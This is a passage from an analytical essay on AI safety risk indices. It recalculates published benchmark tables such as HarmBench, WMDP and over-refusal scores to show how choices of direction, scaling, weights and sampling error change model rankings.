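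For success rates, U can be converted to a risk value of 1 − 1/U, with negative results set to 0. A U of 1 becomes 0, a U of 5 becomes 0.8 and an infinite U becomes 1. If the model never makes anyone fail who would otherwise have succeeded, the risk value is the share of successes that would not have happened without the model. In the malware pilot, the average of 58% gives 1 − 25/58 = 0.57. Group A's average gives 0.65 and group B's gives 0.34, so the risk value depends a lot on which group was right. It doesn't measure how many attacks there would be or how much damage each would do.

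Trials with human participants are slow, so Vaccaro and colleagues suggest estimating the uplift of new models from benchmark scores:

U = β₁ × benchmark 1 + β₂ × benchmark 2 + …

Researchers would fit the coefficients using results from models that had already been through trials, and run a new trial when the predicted uplift passed a threshold. In principle, the fit would determine each benchmark's direction from evidence. A positive coefficient would mean that a higher score goes with more uplift for that harm, and its size would set the benchmark's weight.

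Ren and colleagues showed that benchmark scores tend to rise together, so their effects would be hard to separate in the regression. TruthfulQA might get a positive coefficient merely because more capable models both answer more truthfully and help attackers more. The method would also need far more trials than researchers have run, and the regression can't include an infinite U.

### The ACSC formula

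The Advanced Cyber Security Center (ACSC), at Northeastern University's Innovation Campus, offers a formula that scores model risk from zero to one. Its toolkit announcement (ACSC, 2026) lists the inputs as jailbreak rates, hallucination rates, poisoning resilience, attack frequency and availability indicators. The announcement gives no equation, weights or inversions, and refers readers to a GitHub repository for more on the calculations.

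Anyone writing such a formula has to decide whether each input on the list raises or lowers risk. Jailbreak rates, hallucination rates and attack frequency all rise with risk. Poisoning resilience, presumably a model's resistance to corrupted training data, falls as risk rises, so it needs inverting. A higher value for availability is safer if the term means that the service stays online, but riskier if it means that attackers can easily get hold of the model.

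Attack frequency also has no natural maximum. To fit it between 0 and 1, the evaluator has to choose a rate that counts as 1, and that choice determines how much frequency affects the estimate. If 100 attacks a month count as 1, then 20 attacks become 0.2, but if 1,000 count as 1, the same 20 attacks become 0.02.

Including attack frequency improves on indices that only test the model, because how often a model is attacked affects how likely harm is. The benefit depends on how the formula combines frequency with the other measures. Suppose a model has a jailbreak rate of 0.6 and an attack frequency of 0. Averaging the two gives a risk of 0.3, while multiplying them gives 0. The product is the better estimate of harm from jailbreaks. But hallucinations mislead ordinary users even when nobody attacks the model, so multiplying all the measures together would wrongly give a risk of 0 for hallucinations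 too.

### Thin data and hidden estimates

One objection to all these methods is that the data are too thin. Five experts, a sample of chat logs and a rough rate of lawsuits can produce a dollar figure that looks far more precise than it is. Yu and colleagues also report Dobbe's argument that probabilistic risk assessment may not suit AI because failures emerge from complex interactions between people, institutions and technology. They reply that this is equally true of nuclear power and aviation, where engineers treat such estimates as incomplete, use them to compare orders of magnitude and find the main sources of risk, and then add safety margins.

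A simple average also contains implicit estimates of prevalence and severity. Averaging Claude 3 Haiku's four failure rates with equal weights gives a figure proportional to expected harm only if prevalence times severity is the same for all four kinds of request. With WildChat's frequencies, this requires one failure on self-harm to be as severe as 119 failures on sexual content (0.0593 / 0.0005). One failure on hate would be as severe as 42 failures on sexual content, and one on violence as severe as 7.5. Some evaluators might accept these ratios, but nobody chose them. The equal weights in the CAIS index imply similar assumptions about its six tests.

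This reply shows that an average is no more neutral than an explicit estimate, but it doesn't show that explicit estimates are accurate. A bad guess about severity could easily produce a worse ranking than equal weights would. A dollar figure may also persuade readers who would have distrusted an index score.

However, an evaluator can often compare models without knowing the uncertain numbers exactly. If two models would serve the same users, the number of requests and the severity of a given harm are the same for both, so they cancel out in a comparison on that harm. These numbers matter only when one model is worse on one harm and the other is worse on another.

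The evaluator can calculate how heavily self-harm failures must count for the ranking to change. Claude 3 Opus had more expected failures in total than Llama 3 8B, but fewer on self-harm. If failures on the other three kinds of request are equally serious, Opus becomes the safer model once a self-harm failure counts more than about 163 times as much as one of the others. An evaluator who thinks the right figure is around 10 can rank Llama as safer with some confidence, as can one who thinks it is around 10,000 and ranks Opus as safer. If the figure could be anywhere between 50 and 500, the evaluator should report that the ranking is undecided. The threshold would fall to about 82 if self-harm requests were twice as common as estimated from the WildChat logs.

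## How the choices change the ranking: one published table recalculated

Most evaluators have to choose a direction, a scale and weights without estimates of prevalence or severity. If an index publishes every test score, anyone can change one of these choices and see whether the ranking changes. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind EuroSafeAI's Systemic Risk Index, gives worst-case scores for nine companies on every test, with higher scores meaning safer models. The alternative rankings in this section are new calculations from those scores, not results from the paper.

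### Adding WMDP to the weapons score

The index's score for weapons risks (CBRN) is the average of two tests of dangerous requests, HarmBench and SOSBench. The index also displays a third test, WMDP, but doesn't grade it. The last two columns of the table add WMDP to the average with equal weight, first in the correct direction and then in the wrong one.

| Company | HarmBench | SOSBench | WMDP, reversed | Published CBRN score | With WMDP | With WMDP in the wrong direction |
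|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 94.4 | 77.0 | 8.1 | 85.7 | 59.8 | 87.8 |
| OpenAI | 96.2 | 68.6 | 4.9 | 82.4 | 56.6 | 86.6 |
| xAI | 95.5 | 35.4 | 5.9 | 65.4 | 45.6 | 75.0 |
| Z.ai | 95.3 | 30.3 | 3.8 | 62.8 | 43.1 | 73.9 |
| Google | 97.2 | 24.6 | 4.2 | 60.9 | 42.0 | 72.5 |
| Alibaba | 85.7 | 21.4 | 3.6 | 53.6 | 36.9 | 67.8 |
| Meta | 59.4 | 15.7 | 9.9 | 37.5 | 28.3 | 55.1 |
| DeepSeek | 50.5 | 8.0 | 1.2 | 29.2 | 19.9 | 52.4 |
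| Mistral | 18.8 | 0.0 | 8.1 | 9.4 | 9.0 | 36.9 |

Anthropic's correct average is (94.4 + 77.0 + 8.1) / 3 = 59.8. An evaluator who wrongly treated hazardous knowledge as a sign of safety would replace 8.1 with 100 − 8.1 = 91.9 and get 87.8.

The order of the nine companies is the same in all three columns. WMDP scores range only from 1.2 to 9.9, and for every pair of companies, the WMDP difference is smaller than the gap between their combined HarmBench and SOSBench scores, so its direction doesn't affect the order. Z.ai and Google have the closest combined scores, with Z.ai 3.8 points higher, but their WMDP scores differ by only 0.4.

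WMDP has a third of the weight here, but it accounts for about 0% of the variation between companies by the covariance measure used earlier for the CAIS index.

This also means that an evaluator who checked only whether the ranking looked sensible would miss a mistake about direction, even though it had raised scores by up to 33 points. The mistake is easy to make because the dashboard displays WMDP scores that are already reversed, while its description calls a high score "the worrying one", which is true of raw accuracy.

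### Stretching every test to the same range

An evaluator who noticed that WMDP had no influence might use min-max rescaling to put each test's scores on a scale from 0 to 100. The next table shows the averages of the three rescaled tests, with ranks in brackets.

| Company | Correct direction | WMDP in the wrong direction | Correct direction, without Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 91.9 (1) | 72.4 (2) | 98.8 (1) |
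| OpenAI | 76.8 (2) | 81.8 (1) | 80.5 (2) |
| xAI | 65.9 (3) | 63.3 (5) | 70.6 (3) |
| Z.ai | 55.60 (5) | 69.0 (3) | 58.20 (5) |
| Google | 55.48 (6) | 65.8 (4) | 58.48 (4) |
| Alibaba | 46.9 (7) | 61.8 (6) | 49.3 (6) |
| Meta | 57.4 (4) | 24.1 (8) | not included |
| DeepSeek | 16.9 (9) | 50.3 (7) | 16.9 (8) |
| Mistral | 26.4 (8) | 6.9 (9) | 33.3 (7) |

With WMDP in the correct direction, Meta rises from seventh to fourth and Mistral passes DeepSeek. Meta's rescaled scores are (59.4 − 18.8) / (97.2 − 18.8) = 51.8% on HarmBench, 15.7 / 77.0 = 20.4% on SOSBench and 100% on WMDP, for an average of 57.4%. After rescaling, Google is 48 points ahead of Meta on HarmBench and 12 ahead on SOSBench, but 66 behind on WMDP, where the gap was 5.7 points before rescaling.

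The OECD manual warns that min-max scaling can give an indicator more influence by widening a narrow range. Here it turns one raw WMDP point into 11.5 scaled points, but one raw SOSBench point into only 1.3. The manual also explains that weights in an average act as rates of exchange. Although the three tests nominally count equally here, a company can offset a loss of almost nine raw points on SOSBench by gaining one on WMDP.

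The published order remains if the evaluator rescales HarmBench and SOSBench but leaves out WMDP, so rescaling alone doesn't cause the change. Switching from min-max to z-scores doesn't avoid the problem, because both produce the same order when all three tests are included.

The direction of WMDP now strongly affects the ranking. Reversing it by mistake puts OpenAI ahead of Anthropic, moves Z.ai up to third, and drops xAI to fifth and Meta to eighth. Anthropic leads OpenAI by only 8.6 points in total on the other two rescaled tests, but their rescaled WMDP scores differ by 36.8 points, so the direction of WMDP determines which of the two ranks higher.

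Even after rescaling, WMDP accounts for only about 18% of the variation in the correctly calculated average, well under a third. HarmBench and SOSBench correlate at 0.70 across the companies, so they tend to move the average in the same direction, but WMDP is almost uncorrelated with the published CBRN score (−0.06). *Ratings and Rankings*, a statistical study of composite indices, finds that correlations between indicators usually prevent index developers from giving each indicator its stated importance by adjusting the weights alone.

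I would not use the stretched ranking, because much of the spread in WMDP scores could be chance. The index has 1,188 questions in 19 benchmarks, or about 63 per benchmark. If WMDP had 63 questions and a model's true score were 5.5, its measured score would have a standard error of about 2.9 points. The average of two such models with independent errors would have a standard error of about 2.0. The standard deviation of the nine companies' scores is 2.7. Sampling error could therefore explain all of the variation between companies if each score came from one model, or about half of it if each score averaged two.

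Meta's rise depends on this small difference. If Meta had scored 8.1 on WMDP instead of 9.9, it would still have the top rescaled score, but the narrower range would raise the others' rescaled scores and Meta would rank sixth. With 63 questions, the difference of 1.8 points is about one question per model.

### When a third company changes the order of two others

Removing Meta from the correctly calculated version puts Google ahead of Z.ai, although neither company's test scores change. Meta set the top of the WMDP range at 9.9. Without Meta, the top is 8.1, so the range shrinks from 8.7 points to 6.9, and Google's 0.4-point lead over Z.ai on WMDP grows from 4.6 rescaled points to 5.8. That is more than Z.ai's combined lead of 5.0 rescaled points on the other two tests.

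Google and Z.ai differ by only 0.13 points on the 100-point average with Meta included and 0.27 without it. Rounding alone could account for the swap. Before rounding, Google's WMDP score of 4.2 and Z.ai's 3.8 could differ by 0.45, which would put Google ahead even with Meta in the comparison. Neither order is evidence that one company is safer. But because the order can depend on which other companies the evaluator included, a reader comparing Google with Z.ai needs to know which ones they were.

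*Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) compares benchmarks to elections in which the tasks are voters and the models are candidates. It distinguishes cardinal benchmarks, which combine numerical scores, from ordinal ones, which combine rankings. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining rankings of three or more candidates can meet a short list of reasonable conditions for every possible set of votes. One condition is that the order of two candidates should depend only on how the voters compare those two.

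An average of ranks violates this condition. On HarmBench, Google ranks first, OpenAI second, xAI third, Z.ai fourth and Anthropic fifth. On SOSBench, Anthropic ranks first and OpenAI second. OpenAI's average rank is therefore 2 and Anthropic's is 3, which reverses their published order. Without xAI and Z.ai in the index, Anthropic would rank third on HarmBench and tie with OpenAI at an average rank of 2. Anthropic trails OpenAI by 1.8 points on HarmBench, and the scores of xAI and Z.ai fall within that gap.

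In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) ranked language models on each of the 57 subjects in the MMLU knowledge test by averaging their ranks for accuracy, speed and length of output. They found that adding a model could reverse the order of two others in 44 of the subjects. For world history, they added Llama-2 to a group of 15 models that were all more accurate. Llama-2 was faster than Claude 3 Opus but slower than GPT-3.5, so it pushed Claude down a place on speed and helped GPT-3.5 overtake it overall.

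One alternative is to compare models two at a time and prefer whichever does better on more tests. Other models can't affect any of these comparisons. Whether or not Meta is included, applying this method to HarmBench, SOSBench and correctly reversed WMDP gives the published CBRN order, except that Google is ahead of Z.ai. Google ranks higher because it leads on two tests, by 1.9 and 0.4 points, while Z.ai leads by 5.7 points on the third. The method ignores the size of each difference, which is a serious weakness when some differences are probably due to chance.

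Pairwise majorities can also form a cycle. If the evaluator gets the direction of WMDP wrong, OpenAI beats Z.ai on HarmBench and SOSBench, Z.ai beats Google on SOSBench and WMDP, and Google beats OpenAI on HarmBench and WMDP. No ranking can agree with all three results. Gordienko and colleagues found similar cycles in 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects when they searched groups of three accuracy and efficiency measures.

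They also identify patterns in the scores that rule out such circles. In one, called single-peakedness, the evaluator can line up the models so that each test's ranking falls steadily on either side of its best model. A test of speed might favour the small models at one end of the line, and a test of accuracy the large ones at the other. Gordienko and colleagues checked 3,486 combinations of models and measures, and the pattern held in every MMLU subject for 1,426 of them. An evaluator could run this check before relying on majorities, but it doesn't show whether each test points in the right direction. Gordienko and colleagues had to reverse speed and length by hand, because lower values were better.

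### Adding over-refusal to the cyber score

The next table adds MITRE False Refusal, the ungraded test on which a higher score means less over-refusal, to the three graded cyber tests. The first calculation weights all four tests equally, and the second gives MITRE False Refusal half of the total weight.

| Company | MITRE False Refusal | Published cyber score | As one of four tests | With half the weight |
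|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 54.6 | 73.3 | 68.6 | 63.9 |
| xAI | 76.9 | 71.2 | 72.6 | 74.0 |
| OpenAI | 66.3 | 67.9 | 67.5 | 67.1 |
| Z.ai | 75.8 | 61.1 | 64.8 | 68.5 |
| Google | 76.3 | 52.3 | 58.3 | 64.3 |
| Alibaba | 85.0 | 47.8 | 57.1 | 66.4 |
| Meta | 88.8 | 34.3 | 47.9 | 61.6 |
| DeepSeek | 90.6 | 23.5 | 40.3 | 57.0 |
| Mistral | 98.8 | 10.2 | 32.4 | 54.5 |

Counting over-refusal as one of four equally weighted tests moves xAI from second to first. Anthropic's four scores average (93.8 + 52.6 + 73.4 + 54.6) / 4 = 68.6, and xAI's average (85.6 + 59.5 + 68.4 + 76.9) / 4 = 72.6. Anthropic leads by a total of 6.3 points across the three graded tests but trails by 22.3 on over-refusal.

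This change needs no rescaling because over-refusal scores already range over 44 points. Companies with high published cyber scores tend to have low over-refusal scores, so adding over-refusal shrinks the gap between first and last from 63 points to 40. The order below second place stays the same because the gaps on the three graded tests were large and those tests still have three quarters of the weight.

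The effect on the ranking depends on how much weight over-refusal gets. xAI passes Anthropic once over-refusal makes up about 9% of the total weight, and OpenAI does too at about 31%. At 50%, Anthropic falls to sixth, behind Alibaba and Google.

This change reflects a real difference between the models, unlike Meta's rise on WMDP. Under the same rough assumption of 63 questions, Anthropic's 22.3-point deficit on over-refusal is about 2.7 times its standard error, or nearly four times if each company's score averages two models with independent errors, so more questions probably wouldn't remove the deficit. The 4.0-point lead that xAI gains on the four-test average is less certain, at about 1.0 to 1.5 times its standard error.

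Whether over-refusal belongs in the score depends on the harm being measured. An agency worried only about attackers might count every refusal as safe and reverse the test's scoring. Anthropic would then lead with 66.3, and OpenAI would pass xAI for second place, 59.4 to 59.2.

Adding a test that disagrees with the others broadens the index but makes the ranking less stable. This matches Zhang and Hardt's general finding that the more diverse a benchmark's tasks are, the more sensitive its ranking is to trivial changes. *BenchBench* (2024), a software package from Social Foundations of Computation that measures this sensitivity, counts a change as trivial if it adds weak models or alters a metric in a way that shouldn't matter.

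A stable ranking can therefore mean that the tests measure much the same thing. SOSBench alone gives the published CBRN order, and averaging it with HarmBench keeps that order until HarmBench has 75% of the weight. The order thus depends little on the choice of weights, but both tests mostly measure refusals, so their agreement is not evidence about hazardous capability.

### What the theory of composite indicators recommends

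People who build country indices have dealt with these problems for decades. The OECD manual's min-max formula gives 1 to the country with the highest value and 0 to the country with the lowest, so it works as intended only if the evaluator has already made higher values mean better results. If someone entered WMDP with its direction reversed, no later step in the calculation would reveal the mistake.

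The manual advises choosing a scaling method that suits both the data and the purpose of the index, then testing whether other methods change the result. It treats all weights as value judgements, whichever method produced them. One option it describes is to give more weight to the most reliable data, though it warns that this can favour whatever is easiest to measure. Here, that option would give WMDP less weight because its scores are so close together.

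Handling correlated indicators also takes some judgement. In the manual's example, the percentage of firms using the internet and the percentage with a website correlated at 0.88. An evaluator could treat these as one thing counted twice or as two aspects of technology use, and the correlation doesn't show which view is right. The same question applies to HarmBench and SOSBench, though their correlation is weaker.

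In *Uncertainty and sensitivity analysis techniques as tools for the quality assessment*, Saisana, Saltelli and Tarantola (2005) proposed two checks for country rankings because critics often doubted that the rankings were robust. Uncertainty analysis measures how much the results vary when the doubtful choices vary. Sensitivity analysis measures how much of that variation comes from each choice.

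Meta's CBRN rank is a simple example. Suppose an evaluator is unsure whether to include WMDP and whether to apply min-max rescaling. Meta's rank in the four possible versions is:

| | Without WMDP | With WMDP |
|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 7 | 7 |
| Min-max | 7 | 4 |

The uncertainty analysis gives a range from fourth to seventh. For the sensitivity analysis, the evaluator fixes one choice at a time and averages over the other. Meta's average rank is 7 without WMDP and (7 + 4) / 2 = 5.5 with it, and these two averages have a variance of 0.5625. The variance of all four ranks is 1.6875, so including WMDP accounts for a third of the variation by itself:

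share due to one choice = variance of the average ranks for its options / variance of all the ranks

Rescaling accounts for another third, by the same calculation. The last third comes from the interaction between the two choices, because Meta moves only if the evaluator makes both. An evaluator who started from the published index and changed one choice at a time would see no effect and miss the problem, which is a good reason to test combinations of choices.

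### Reporting a range of ranks

The OECD manual suggests varying the choice of indicators, the errors in the data, the method for filling in missing values, the scaling method, the weighting scheme, the values of the weights and the rule for combining the scores. It says evaluators generally report the results as ranks with uncertainty bounds. With many choices, a computer can sample thousands of combinations, but a few well-chosen alternatives are easier for readers to check.

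The index's overall score is the equally weighted average of four categories. The next table recalculates it under ten rules that vary the tests, weights, scaling and type of average. Only two pairs of neighbouring companies ever change places, so the table shows the scores of xAI and Z.ai and any other change in the ranking.

| Rule | xAI | Z.ai | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 59.6 | 59.3 | None |
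| Equal weight for each of the 17 graded tests | 50.6 | 53.1 | None |
| Geometric mean of the four categories | 58.4 | 58.9 | None |
| Min-max rescaling of the four categories | 71.1 | 73.7 | None |
| WMDP added to the CBRN category, not rescaled | 54.6 | 54.3 | None |
| Over-refusal added to the cyber category as one of four tests | 59.9 | 60.2 | None |
| Without CBRN | 57.6 | 58.1 | None |
| Without cyber offence | 55.7 | 58.6 | DeepSeek passes Meta |
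| Without loss of control | 59.3 | 57.3 | None |
| Without harmful manipulation | 65.6 | 63.0 | None |

Under all ten rules, Anthropic is first, OpenAI second, Google fifth, Alibaba sixth and Mistral ninth. Z.ai and xAI are each third or fourth, with Z.ai ahead under six of the rules. Meta and DeepSeek are each seventh or eighth. Averaging each company's ranks in the four categories would leave both pairs tied.

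The overall order therefore changes much less than the order within a category. When xAI passes Anthropic on cyber offence, Anthropic still ranks first overall because it leads the other three categories. The overall order also stays as published if the CBRN category is replaced with the stretched version that puts Meta fourth. But the cyber category is more relevant to someone choosing a model for security work, and first place there depends on whether over-refusal counts.

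The range depends on which rules the evaluator considers reasonable, and including enough odd rules could make any ranking look arbitrary. It should exclude results from entering WMDP in the wrong direction, which is a mistake, but include results from counting over-refusal, because evaluators can reasonably disagree about whether that is a harm. Min-max rescaling of WMDP is a less clear case. Many evaluators use it routinely, but here it magnifies differences that may be mostly noise, so I would report its results separately from the main range, as a stress test.

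Evaluators should choose the rules before they see the results, and give a reason for each. Otherwise a company could argue for whichever rules kept it in first place. When evaluators report a range, they should also show which rule produces each end, so that a reader who rejects a rule can ignore the end it produces.

### Keeping sampling error separate

The range across rules does not include sampling error in the test scores. Another set of questions would have produced somewhat different scores under the same rule.

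Sampling error could easily reverse the order of xAI and Z.ai, whose published scores differ by 0.3 points. The single loss-of-control test has a quarter of the overall weight. If it had 63 questions marked right or wrong, a model scoring 60 would have a standard error of about 6 points on the test, which would add about 1.5 points of error to its overall score. Averaging two models with independent errors would reduce this to about 1.1 points.

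Another discrepancy, larger than that gap, is in Alibaba's worst-case score. Emmerson and colleagues give it as 49.28 in their table of models and 48.3 on the company dashboard, even though Alibaba has only one model in the index. The table and the dashboard may combine the tests differently, but a difference of a few tenths is still too small to support a ranking.

To measure sampling error, an evaluator can keep one rule fixed and resample the questions. For each test, a computer randomly draws as many questions as the test contains, with repeats allowed, so some questions appear more than once and others not at all. It uses the same draw for every company because they all answered the same questions. It then recalculates the scores and ranks. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of a company's ranks gives its sampling range. EuroSafeAI has released its code and data, so outsiders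 could do this for the index.

The evaluator should keep all altered versions of a question together when resampling. A model that fails one version of a request is more likely to fail another, so treating the versions as separate questions would make the results look more precise than they are. The evaluator should also check the grading models for errors separately, since resampling questions won't reveal a grader that is consistently too harsh.

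Each company then gets two ranges, one across rules and one from sampling. More questions would narrow the sampling range, but narrowing the range across rules requires an argument about harms and their weights. Combining the two into a single margin would hide this difference. Even if Anthropic's and xAI's models answered thousands more security questions, the cyber ranking would still depend on whether refusing an honest network administrator counts as a risk.
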